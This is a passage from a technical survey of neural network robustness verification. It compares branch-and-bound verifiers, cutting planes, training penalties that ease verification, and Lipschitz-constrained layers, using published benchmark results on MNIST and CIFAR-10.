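Its lowest value on the whole range is 0.25 − c, at x = −1, which is outside the subproblem. Subtracting βx with β = c/2 leaves 0.25 − c/2 for every x. Linear programming would give the same bound for this subproblem. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN, with the best multipliers and lower slopes, always matches the linear programming bound if the neuron ranges stay fixed. Like CROWN, β-CROWN runs on graphics processors without a solver.

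Later verifiers added cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that all achievable combinations of neuron values satisfy but some combinations in the relaxation violate. For the cancelling pair, one such condition is that the first neuron's output is at least as large as the second's. Adding it to the two triangles raises the bound to 0.25 without any split.

Useful cuts are hard to find in a large network. GCP-CROWN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, gets them from a commercial mixed-integer solver. The solver runs on the CPU with its own branching switched off, while branch and bound runs on the GPU and adds new cuts as they arrive.

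*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, which derives cuts from subproblems that the verifier has already proved. If the verifier proves that no violation is possible with one neuron on and another off, a cut can exclude that combination from the rest of the search. Clip-and-Verify uses splits to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons and can be combined with any of these methods.

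The table gives verified accuracies for three adversarially trained networks. The 2025 figures are from Zhou and colleagues, who also reran the earlier verifiers.

| Method | CNN-B-Adv, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-A-Adv, MNIST, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 21.5% | 35.5% | 1.0% |
| Semidefinite relaxation (2020) | 32.8% | 39.6% | 43.4% |
| β-CROWN (2021) | 46.5% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
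| GCP-CROWN (2022) | 48.5% | 48.5% | 72.0% |
| BICCOS (2025 rerun) | 51.0% | 48.5% | 76.0% |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS (2025) | 51.5% | 48.5% | 76.0% |
| Attack accuracy | 65.0% | 50.0% | 76.5% |

The semidefinite result for CNN-B-Adv covers 500 images and the later ones only 200. This probably makes little difference, since PGD accuracy was 64.0% on the larger set and 65.0% on the smaller. But with 200 images, each image counts for half a percentage point, and Clip-and-Verify verified only one more than BICCOS on CNN-B-Adv. Newer hardware and software also account for some of the progress. In the 2025 rerun, β-CROWN reached 47.0% on CNN-B-Adv and GCP-CROWN 49.5%, slightly more than in the original papers.

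The speed gain is clearer than these small differences. On CNN-B-Adv, the semidefinite method took more than 25 hours per image across all the incorrect classes, while β-CROWN took 32 seconds on average. In a direct comparison on two networks, β-CROWN also gave tighter bounds for all 100 images on each network.

Verification is now almost complete on the MNIST network, where only one image in 200 has been neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. On CNN-B-Adv, 27 of the 200 images remain undecided. Even so, CNN-B-Adv is provably robust on 51.5% of its test images, while the smaller CNN-A-Adv can be robust on at most 50.0%, so the larger network is at least slightly more robust here as well as harder to verify.

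Transformers are even harder to verify, because they contain operations such as softmax that do not split into a few linear pieces. A verifier can divide the range of such an operation, but it is difficult to guarantee that the search will finish. In Zhou and colleagues' test of a small vision transformer with about 76,000 weights, β-CROWN proved 59.0% of the benchmark's problems. Adding Clip-and-Verify raised this to 61.0% and halved the average time. The upper bound from attacks was 100%, so the other 39% of the problems remained unresolved.

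### Changes measured by Euclidean length

The clearest improvement in 2026 is in verification against changes limited by Euclidean length, where the set of permitted changes is a ball instead of a box. Most linear bound propagation methods enclose each layer's inputs in a box, which fits a ball badly. In n dimensions, the corners of the enclosing box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, a factor of about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

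Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe a method that tracks how a layer's weights stretch and rotate the ball. An exact treatment would require a large semidefinite program at every step, so they replace it with a simpler condition that is stricter but still gives valid bounds. They combine the method with branch and bound. The table compares it with BICCOS, both limited to 150 seconds. The MNIST figures for standard and adversarial training are for the same architecture.

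| Network | Euclidean radius | Attack accuracy | Verified by BICCOS | Verified by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 0.15 | 98% | 30.5% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 25% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 49% |

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network has a smaller gap between proof and attack than the standard one, even though its radius is larger, so adversarial training does not always make a network hard to verify. The verified accuracies from BICCOS, 3.5% for the adversarially trained network and 30.5% for the standard one, would suggest the opposite. Comparing networks by verified accuracy can be misleading when most images are undecided.

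These radii are small compared with the usual per-pixel limits. A Euclidean change of 32/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by just over half a brightness step. The results therefore do not show that the method would close the gap for CNN-B-Adv, where every value can change by up to two steps.

### Attacks that use branch and bound

A verifier's unfinished subproblems can also help an attacker, because they show where an adversarial example might still exist. In 2022 Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this idea to build an attack in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. Most attacks search among images, but theirs searches among patterns of neurons that are on or off, using bounds from verification to decide which patterns look most promising.

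The attack keeps a limited number of subproblems with low bounds and splits them further. It also collects the best images from ordinary attacks that narrowly failed. If most neurons have the same state across these images, the attack can fix those states and search over the remaining neurons. Discarding subproblems makes the search faster but means that, as with other attacks, a failure does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

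Searching over activation patterns can find adversarial inputs that PGD misses. In the example with neurons that switch on at x = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, PGD misses the narrow dip in the margin because it never moves from x = 0. But when only the first neuron is on, the margin is 0.5 − 10(x − 0.6), which falls to −0.5 at x = 0.7. Once the attack tries that pattern, it needs only a linear bound to find the adversarial input.

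The branch-and-bound attack found some adversarial examples on hard problems where existing attacks had all failed. It was also faster and more successful than a general mixed-integer solver used as an attack. This confirms that some images withstand strong attacks only because the attacks search badly. The experiments concentrated on hard cases, so they do not show how common such images are.

### Missed attacks or weak proofs

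An image can remain undecided because the attacks missed an adversarial perturbation, or because none exists but the verifier could not prove it. Evidence from networks that later became easier to verify mostly points to the second explanation.

For the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv, the gap between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack was about 33 points with the semidefinite proof and is now half a point. Verified accuracy rose while the attack accuracy in the published tables stayed at 76.5%, so nearly all of the earlier gap was due to weak proofs. The gap for CNN-B-Adv has shrunk from about 31 points to 13.5, also because verified accuracy rose.

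Missed attacks made a smaller difference where exact search could measure their effect. For Salman and colleagues' networks trained on bounds, PGD overstated true robust accuracy by 1.1 points at radius 0.1 and by about 2.5 points at 0.2 and 0.3. For the adversarially trained MLP-A, PGD overstated it by at least 2.9 points. If PGD were about as unreliable on CNN-B-Adv, missed attacks would account for two or three of the remaining 13.5 points, and weak proofs would account for the rest.

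That estimate is a large extrapolation from small MNIST networks to a convolutional network on photographs. The undecided images are also atypical. Verifiers settle the easy cases first, so the remaining images probably have margins close to zero, where both attacks and proofs are most likely to fail. Missed attacks could therefore be more common among the last 27 images than among those already settled.

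The two CIFAR-10 networks give another reason to suspect that the gap comes from the proofs rather than the attacks. Both were adversarially trained and tested on the same images at the same radius, but the gap is 1.5 points for CNN-A-Adv and 13.5 for CNN-B-Adv. CNN-B has twice as many neurons, and each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases a verifier has to check. Attacks do not get harder at a comparable rate. Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap widened further in preliminary tests on larger networks.

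Verification has been much less successful on some other adversarially trained networks, including one on which De Palma proved only 1.2% of images robust. For these networks, nobody knows how much of the gap is due to weak proofs. The networks at the top of RobustBench are far larger than CNN-B, and their radius of 8/255 is four times CNN-B's. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that all branch-and-bound verifiers were limited to relatively small models, far from the scale of ImageNet. Five years later, the vision transformer with 76,000 weights is still roughly their limit for modern architectures that have had no special training.

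## Controlled comparisons: which penalties make networks easier to verify

Verifiers can prove or disprove robustness on almost every image for some adversarially trained networks and almost none for others of similar size, so the difficulty of verification must depend partly on the weights that training produces. Researchers have tried to influence those weights with penalties. In the clearest tests, they train one architecture several times, changing only the penalty, and run the same verifier on every network.

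### Weight penalties and pruning

In the example of two cancelling neurons, weight decay made a robust network verifiable by shrinking every weight by a fixed percentage per step. An L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of each weight's absolute value to the loss, instead shrinks each weight by a fixed amount per step.

Suppose one weight is 0.5 and another is 0.001. One step of 1% weight decay shrinks them to 0.495 and 0.00099, and repeating it never brings either to zero. An L1 penalty that subtracts 0.0001 per step removes the small weight in ten steps and barely changes the large one. If the small weight helps to separate the classes, the rest of the loss pushes it back up, so an L1 penalty mostly removes weights the network doesn't need.

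Zero weights make verification easier because they leave fewer terms in the linear programs that many verifiers solve. Small weights also narrow the range of each neuron's input, so fewer neurons are unstable.

Xiao and colleagues point out that adversarial training already acts a little like an L1 penalty. If the margin is a linear function w·x + b of the image, an attacker can lower it by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so training on attacked images favours small and zero weights. They saw the same tendency in deeper networks, but it was too weak to make exact verification fast.

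Pruning removes parts of the network outright. Xiao and colleagues set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. They also pruned ReLU neurons that rarely change state. They replaced a neuron with a constant zero if it was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and let its input pass through unchanged if it was off for fewer than 10%. Pruning these neurons changed the network's output on some images but hardly affected its accuracy.

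### The ReLU-stability loss

Xiao and colleagues also designed a penalty on unstable neurons. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, it is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is positive if the neuron is stable and negative if it is unstable. The penalty is close to −1 for a range from l = 1 to u = 3, about −0.76 for a range from −0.1 to 0.1, 0 for a range from −1 to 1, and almost 1 for a range from −3 to 3. Training could not use the number of unstable neurons as the penalty, because that number stays constant under tiny changes to the weights and so provides no useful gradient.

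Interval arithmetic gives l and u and is fast enough to repeat at every training step. It can make a neuron's range too wide but never too narrow, so the penalty covers every unstable neuron and some stable ones. To tighten the ranges, Xiao and colleagues combine layers wherever a neuron is always on. For example, if z lies between 0 and 1, two neurons that compute z + 2 and 2 − z are both always on. Plain interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5, while the combined calculation gives exactly 4.

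The table shows the results of adding these methods one after another to adversarial training. The networks have two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, and are tested on MNIST at radius 0.1. The times exclude setting up each problem.

| Training | Unstable neurons | Solving time per image | Standard accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% |
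| + L1 penalty | 505 | 22.0 s | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% |
| + pruning of small weights | 503 | 11.7 s | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% |
| + pruning of neurons | 278 | 6.4 s | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| + ReLU-stability loss | 101 | 0.49 s | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |

The L1 penalty made the largest difference. The verifier's time limit was an hour per image for the plain adversarially trained network and 120 seconds for the others, so the rise from 19% to 82% came despite a much shorter limit. The longer limit also inflates the average time in the first row, because an image that times out counts for the full hour. The 19% figure covers only 100 images, but sampling error could not explain a gap of 63 points.

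Pruning small weights left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged but halved the solving time, so solving time depends on the size of the linear programs as well as the number of cases. The stability loss then made solving 13 times faster. A heavier version made it 65 times faster but lowered standard accuracy by one percentage point. Since Xiao and colleagues added the methods cumulatively, the results don't show how well the stability loss would work without the L1 penalty.

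An L1 penalty does not always help this much. De Palma's adversarially trained network also had one, but a verifier proved it robust on only 1.2% of images.

On CIFAR-10, the benefit was smaller or came with a larger drop in standard accuracy. At 2/255, the stability loss raised verified accuracy only from 45.53% to 45.93%, and standard accuracy fell by 3.5 points. At 8/255, the average number of unstable neurons fell from 666 to 54 and verified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but standard accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than a digit classifier.

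### Adversarially trained networks without a useful bound

Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, compared standard, adversarial and certified training on a similar convolutional architecture. Their verifier computes bounds from a dual problem, and during certified training a second network learns to choose good multipliers for each image. Poor multipliers can make a bound looser but never invalid.

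The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 99.23% | 47.06% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 99.40% | 95.34% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 98.80% | 97.13% | 95.56% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Adversarial | 92.96% | 76.37% | 0% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Certified | 83.41% | 66.86% | 62.44% |
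| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Adversarial | 61.00% | 31.92% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Certified | 48.64% | 32.72% | 26.67% |

On MNIST, the certified network is provably slightly more robust than the adversarially trained one. It is robust on at least 95.56% of the images, while the adversarially trained network is robust on at most 95.34%. On SVHN, the adversarially trained network could be the more robust one. It did almost ten points better under attack, and its verified accuracy of zero does not indicate how robust it is.

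Dvijotham and colleagues could not get a useful bound for any adversarially trained convolutional network, so they used smaller fully connected networks with an L1 penalty. These gave useful bounds, but even with a tuned penalty, the bounds were weaker than the certified network's at every time limit. The certified network was nearly as easy to verify as possible, with bounds close to the attack results after only 15 milliseconds per image.

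These results and the 82% that Xiao and colleagues verified with an L1 penalty came from very different verifiers, so they don't necessarily conflict. Xiao and colleagues used an exact search with up to two minutes per image, while Dvijotham and colleagues relied on a relaxation. A penalty can therefore make exact search practical even if a loose relaxation still cannot verify the network.

### Later penalties on unstable neurons

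The stability loss uses neuron ranges for one radius. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, argue that its benefit can fade when the radius changes. Their penalty needs no interval bounds. For each training image, an attack looks for a permitted image that changes the neurons' inputs as much as possible. The penalty is smaller when the two images give the neurons in each layer similar inputs.

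The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and only approximates stability. If a layer's inputs change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), the similarity stays above 0.999 even though the second neuron has switched off. The attack can also fail to find the image that switches the most neurons, whereas interval arithmetic flags every unstable neuron.

The penalty still helped in practice. Liu and colleagues tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and report verification speed-ups of up to 450%. Combining the penalty with existing training methods made networks, especially large ones, even easier to verify.

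Adversarial training can raise verified accuracy by increasing margins, even if the bounds are no tighter. In Salman and colleagues' comparison at radius 0.05, exact search verified far more images on the adversarially trained network than on the standard one. Liu and colleagues also write that adversarial training does not make networks easier to verify, which is too general given this result.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, combined larger margins with tighter bounds. Their method, IBP-R, minimises

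loss at the attacked image + ρ · (sum of triangle areas) + λ · (sum of absolute weights).

The training attacks may change each pixel value by more than the radius used for verification, reaching 4.2/255 for a test radius of 2/255. The second term uses the triangle relaxation, whose area is ½·(−l)·u for an unstable neuron and zero for a stable one. Interval bound propagation computes l and u, the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input.

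The area penalty gives a stronger signal than the stability loss for neurons with wide ranges. If a neuron's range is −3 to 3, raising the lower end to −2.9 reduces the area from 4.5 to 4.35, while the stability loss changes by less than a millionth. Training with the area penalty can therefore keep narrowing a range that is still far from stable.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results. COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) trains a network layer by layer and runs its attacks inside a relaxation of the earlier layers. De Palma and colleagues trained the COLT and IBP-R networks three times each and took the other figures from earlier papers.

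| Training | Standard, 2/255 | Attack, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP-R | 78.19% | 66.39% | 61.97% | 51.43% | 31.89% | 27.87% |
| COLT | 78.37% | 65.66% | 61.88% | 51.94% | 31.68% | 28.73% |
| ReLU-stability loss | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |
| IBP training, larger network | 66.84% | not given | 52.85% | 48.28% | not given | 34.42% |

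Only the comparison between IBP-R and COLT is controlled. The two are nearly equal at 2/255, but IBP-R trains in less than a third of the time. The network with the stability loss had a different architecture, and its verifier had 120 seconds per image instead of 1,800. At 8/255, IBP training did better than either hybrid method, though with a network about eight times as large.

Comparing IBP-R with CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained network of about the same size, gives a rough idea of what the penalties add. IBP-R's standard accuracy is two percentage points lower, but its verified accuracy is ten points higher, even though it was measured with an older verifier.

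De Palma and colleagues did not train a network with the larger attacks alone, so their results cannot show how much of the gain comes from the area penalty. They also tuned the settings on the test images, which is common in this field and may make the figures slightly too high.

### Lipschitz and output constraints

Other penalties limit how much the network's output may change. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, trained the same small architecture, with 30 hidden neurons, in four ways:

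- Standard training used no constraint.
- Classification training penalised any permitted image on which the correct class had a probability below 0.52.
- Output training penalised changes of more than 10 in the class scores.
- Lipschitz training penalised changes in the scores of more than ten times the change in the image.

They then ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on 200 test images at radius 0.1. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs. The table gives the share of images with a proof that the answer stays right and the share with a proof that the scores change by at most 10.

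| Training | Fashion, right answer | Fashion, limited change | Signs, right answer | Signs, limited change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Classification | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Output | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Lipschitz | 34.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

Limiting how much the outputs can change does not guarantee the right answer. If each score can change by up to 10, the margin between two scores can fall by 20, so an image with a smaller margin could still be misclassified. A network can also meet the limit by scaling down all its scores, without changing any of its decisions.

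Lipschitz training did best on both datasets, but the comparison favours it. At radius 0.1, its constraint allows a change of at most 10 × 0.1 = 1, while output training allows 10. Output training might have done as well with a limit of 1. Marabou also could not prove that the Lipschitz network met its full constraint for any image.

Casadio and colleagues tested adversarial training only with attacks, not proofs, so their study cannot show whether it makes networks easier to verify than Lipschitz training does. In the attacks, it improved robustness more than output training did. But it had the lowest standard accuracy on the larger networks tested this way, which had 100 hidden neurons. Its accuracy was 85.1% on clothing and 83.5% on traffic signs, compared with 88.2% and 92.4% for standard training and 86.6% and 93.1% for Lipschitz training.

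### Dropout and batch normalisation

None of these experiments varies dropout or batch normalisation on its own, so it is unknown whether either makes networks easier or harder to verify. Dropout switches off random neurons during training but not afterwards, so it can affect verification only through the trained weights. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values. As Dvijotham and colleagues note, it becomes a fixed linear step after training, so a verifier can treat it exactly. It adds no unstable neurons, but it may change how many neurons in the next layer are unstable.

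### Standard, adversarial and certified training in large networks

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) tested much larger networks. Its verifier, GPUPoly, runs on graphics processors and computes bounds as tight as CROWN's. GPUPoly does not use branch and bound, so it leaves some cases undecided.

The comparison covers two residual architectures, ResNetTiny (311,000 neurons) and ResNet18 (558,000 neurons), verified on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. One version of each was trained adversarially with PGD and another with DiffAI, a certified training method. The table also includes a looser verifier based mainly on interval bounds.

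| Network | Training | Radius | Standard accuracy | Verified by GPUPoly | Verified by looser method | Median GPUPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | Adversarial | 1/500 | 76.8% | 65.1% | 0% | 11.7 s |
| ResNetTiny | Certified | 8/255 | 37.1% | 24.4% | 20.3% | 0.004 s |
| ResNet18 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 82.3% | 64.8% | 0% | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | Certified | 8/255 | 37.2% | 26.8% | 13.8% | 0.017 s |

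The radii differ by a factor of almost 16, so the verified accuracies do not show which training method is better. The verification times are more informative. GPUPoly was more than 20,000 times faster on the certified ResNet18, even though that network was tested at the larger radius, which normally makes verification harder. According to Müller and colleagues, certified networks have relatively few unstable neurons, and GPUPoly avoids most of the work on them by skipping calculations that cannot improve a bound.

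The looser method could not prove robustness for any image on the adversarially trained networks or on three networks with standard training, two on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. On those three, GPUPoly proved robustness for 20,695 of 25,352 correctly classified images. Verified accuracy for networks without certified training can therefore be high or zero depending on the verifier.

GPUPoly's results for adversarially trained networks also show that network size alone does not prevent verification if the radius is small enough. But a radius of 1/500 is only about half a brightness step. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so the permitted set contains no other image that could be saved in such a file.

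### A conflicting result on CIFAR-10

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, conclude that the better training method depends on the dataset. IBP training gave the highest verified accuracy on MNIST, while PGD training was far ahead on CIFAR-10. They used small fully connected networks with about 191,000 weights that apply the same layers repeatedly, and tested 512 random images at each radius. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with the radius also given in brightness steps.

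| Training | 0.001 (0.26 steps) | 0.002 (0.51) | 0.004 (1.02) | 0.006 (1.53) | 0.008 (2.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 55% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| IBP | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| PGD | 94% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 58% |

The highest figure, 94%, is for changes of about a quarter of a brightness step. It is also implausible as a verified accuracy, which counts only images the network classifies correctly. The PGD network would need a standard accuracy of at least 94%, but the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench average 93.65% and are far larger. Deshmukh and colleagues do not report standard accuracies. Perhaps they calculated the percentage from correctly classified images alone. They may instead have counted an image as robust if the network's answer stayed the same, right or wrong, in which case a network that gives every image the same label would score 100%.

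The IBP network also seems to have trained badly, since its results are slightly worse than the standard network's at the smallest radii and no better elsewhere. Other IBP networks do much better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with verified accuracies of 52.85% in De Palma and colleagues' table and 55.99% in CTBENCH. Dvijotham and colleagues trained a network on interval bounds alone at radius 0.03, nearly four times the largest radius here, and verified 27.79% of the images.

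Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that IBP fails because CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images. In their formula, the width of the bounds grows with the number of inputs times the radius. That product is about 25 for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.008 and 78 for MNIST at 0.1, so with similar weights the bounds should be narrower on CIFAR-10. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the PGD network was trained at a radius of 8/255 and the IBP network at only 2/255.

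The MNIST results contain a clearer sign of error. For IBP training, the reported share of verified images rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 77% at 0.06. Such a rise is impossible for one network on the same images, because a proof at 0.06 also covers every smaller radius. Deshmukh and colleagues drew a new random sample for each radius, but with 512 images that would cause differences of a few percentage points, not 59. They may have combined results from networks trained at different radii, or the verification code may have a fault.

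*Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) provides a rough check, using an incomplete verifier on 500 CIFAR-10 images and networks that other researchers had trained. At 0.2/255, the verifier proved 51% of the images robust for standard training, 47% for PGD training, and 53% for both COLT and a certified method related to IBP. At 2/255, the figures were 26.6% for PGD, 45.6% for COLT and 37.6% for the certified method. The architectures differ, so this is not a controlled comparison either, but the results don't support a large lead for PGD training.

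PGD training could still give higher verified accuracy than IBP training at very small radii. As the radius approaches zero, verified accuracy approaches standard accuracy, which is often higher after adversarial training than after IBP training. *Veriphi* is therefore weak evidence about the methods themselves, and its results at radii below one brightness step are little help in predicting results on the usual benchmarks.

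### Changes to the function and changes to its bounds

A penalty can raise verified accuracy by making a network more robust or only by making proofs easier. Xiao and colleagues' data help to separate these effects because their exact verifier found misclassified images that PGD had missed. The table gives the possible range of true robust accuracy, from verified accuracy to the lower of the upper bounds found by PGD and the verifier. All the networks used adversarial training, an L1 penalty and pruning.

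| Dataset and radius | Standard accuracy without → with stability loss | Robust accuracy without it | Robust accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58–94.45% | 94.33–94.38% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45–90.71% | 89.79–89.98% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99–83.83% | 80.68–81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53–50.23% | 45.93–47.79% |
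| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09–31.28% | 20.27–22.74% |

In every row, the range of possible true robust accuracy with the stability loss lies inside the range without it, so true robust accuracy may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. This holds even on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where verified accuracy almost tripled. Standard accuracy fell by ten points in that row, so the loss clearly changed the function the network computes. PGD accuracy also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the network probably became less robust as well as easier to verify.

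The exact search also showed that PGD had greatly overestimated one network's robustness. On MNIST at 0.3, the network trained with the stability loss was 92.05% accurate under 40-step PGD, but its true robust accuracy was at most 81.70%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least a tenth of the images, compared with one to three percent in Salman and colleagues' networks.

The L1 penalty and pruning small weights come closest to changing only the bounds. On MNIST at 0.1, they raised verified accuracy from 19% to 89.13%, while standard accuracy and PGD accuracy each moved by less than 0.4 points. Xiao and colleagues chose the heaviest L1 penalty that did not reduce test accuracy. A heavier one would remove useful weights and change the network's function as well. Weight decay should work similarly, but none of these studies tests it alone.

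Adversarial training changes the function, as Salman and colleagues' proofs confirm for small networks. The Lipschitz penalty probably does too, because Marabou is a complete verifier and the networks had only 30 hidden neurons, so easier proofs alone are unlikely to explain the rise from 1.5% to 34%. IBP-R is designed both to change the function, using larger attacks to increase the margin, and to make proofs easier, using penalties on areas and weights to tighten the bounds.

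Even a mild penalty or a little pruning produces a different network, and the proofs apply only to the new network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) raises this objection to stability penalties and to methods that replace stable neurons with linear ones. If engineers prune a network to verify it but deploy the unpruned version, they have no proof for the network in use.

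## Networks built so that small input changes cause small output changes

Networks trained with the penalties described so far still need a verifier to prove that they are robust. A limit on a network's Lipschitz constant can be used to prove robustness without a separate verifier, because it restricts how fast the margin can fall as the image changes.

### From a margin to a safe radius

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Suppose that, for every wrong class i, the score difference f_y − f_i has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. If an attacker moves the image x by a distance r to x′, each difference can fall by at most L·r. Each one starts at the margin m or higher, so

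f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) ≥ m − L·r.

The right-hand side is positive when r is below m/L, so the classification stays correct within that distance. With m = 1.5 and L = 3, the safe radius is 0.5. Once L is known, the check takes one pass through the network per image. But it is incomplete, because L describes the margin's steepest fall anywhere, and the margin may fall more slowly near a particular image.

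Many papers state the Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of class scores. In Euclidean distance, a change of size s in that vector can alter the difference between two scores by up to √2·s, so the predicted class cannot change within a radius of m/(√2·L), where m is the gap between the top two scores. In ℓ∞ distance, one score can fall by s while another rises by s, so the radius is m/(2L). Multiplying all scores by ten can mask gradients, but it changes neither radius because m and L both grow tenfold.

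### The product of ten layers

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*), but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an easy upper bound. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant in Euclidean distance is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any input. A ReLU layer has a constant of at most 1.

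The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Consider a ten-layer network that takes two numbers. The odd layers double the first number and halve the second, and the even layers do the reverse. After ten layers both numbers are back to their original size, so the true constant is 1. But every layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the first output is the margin and equals 1.5, the true constant gives a safe radius of 1.5, while the product gives about 0.0015. The product is too large because it is exact only when every layer stretches the same direction, and these layers alternate between two.

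Neurons that cancel each other also make the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants a loose bound, as they do with IBP. In the two-neuron example with a margin of 0.25 everywhere, the product is 2c, so it proves robustness between −1 and 1 only if c is below 0.125, half the limit for IBP.

A large margin therefore guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known and small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but this drops to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. The other network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a margin of only 0.34 guarantees that its prediction stays the same within a distance of about 0.24.

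### Soft penalties and hard constraints

Cisse and colleagues tried to control the constant with a penalty in their Parseval networks of 2017. For each weight matrix W, they added

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²

to the loss, where I is the identity matrix and the norm adds up the squared entries. The penalty is zero only if W preserves the length of every input, which makes its spectral norm 1. For square matrices this means that W is orthogonal. Ten such layers have a product of 1, with nothing lost in the multiplication.

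The penalty competes with the classification loss, so training ends near the penalty's minimum rather than at it. If each of ten layers ends with a norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is 1.63. Researchers can still obtain a valid bound by measuring the layers after training, but they cannot determine its value in advance from the penalty.

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators, divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. The estimate usually comes from power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector and approaches the true norm from below. If it stops early, the divisor is too small and the layer's Lipschitz constant ends up slightly above 1. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) recommends methods that approach the norm from above, since a guarantee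 needs an upper bound.

A layer is called 1-Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two inputs. A hard constraint on the weights can guarantee this, apart from rounding errors. Training adjusts an unconstrained square matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into the weights. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for every θ and therefore preserves distances. When θ is 2×2, the result is a rotation, and training changes only its angle.

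Extending the idea to convolutions is harder. Lai and colleagues warn that two popular constructions, SOC and LOT, rely on approximations that can break the constraint. Their own BRO layer avoids approximation by using the formula I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is a reflection when V has a single column.

The activation functions between the matrices matter too. ReLU turns all negative inputs into zero, which reduces differences that the later layers of a 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge again. Many designs instead use MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs and keeps all their values. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a transformer-based design with Lipschitz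 constraints that reaches a verified accuracy of 63.2% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about the same as an SOC network.

### Training for a large margin

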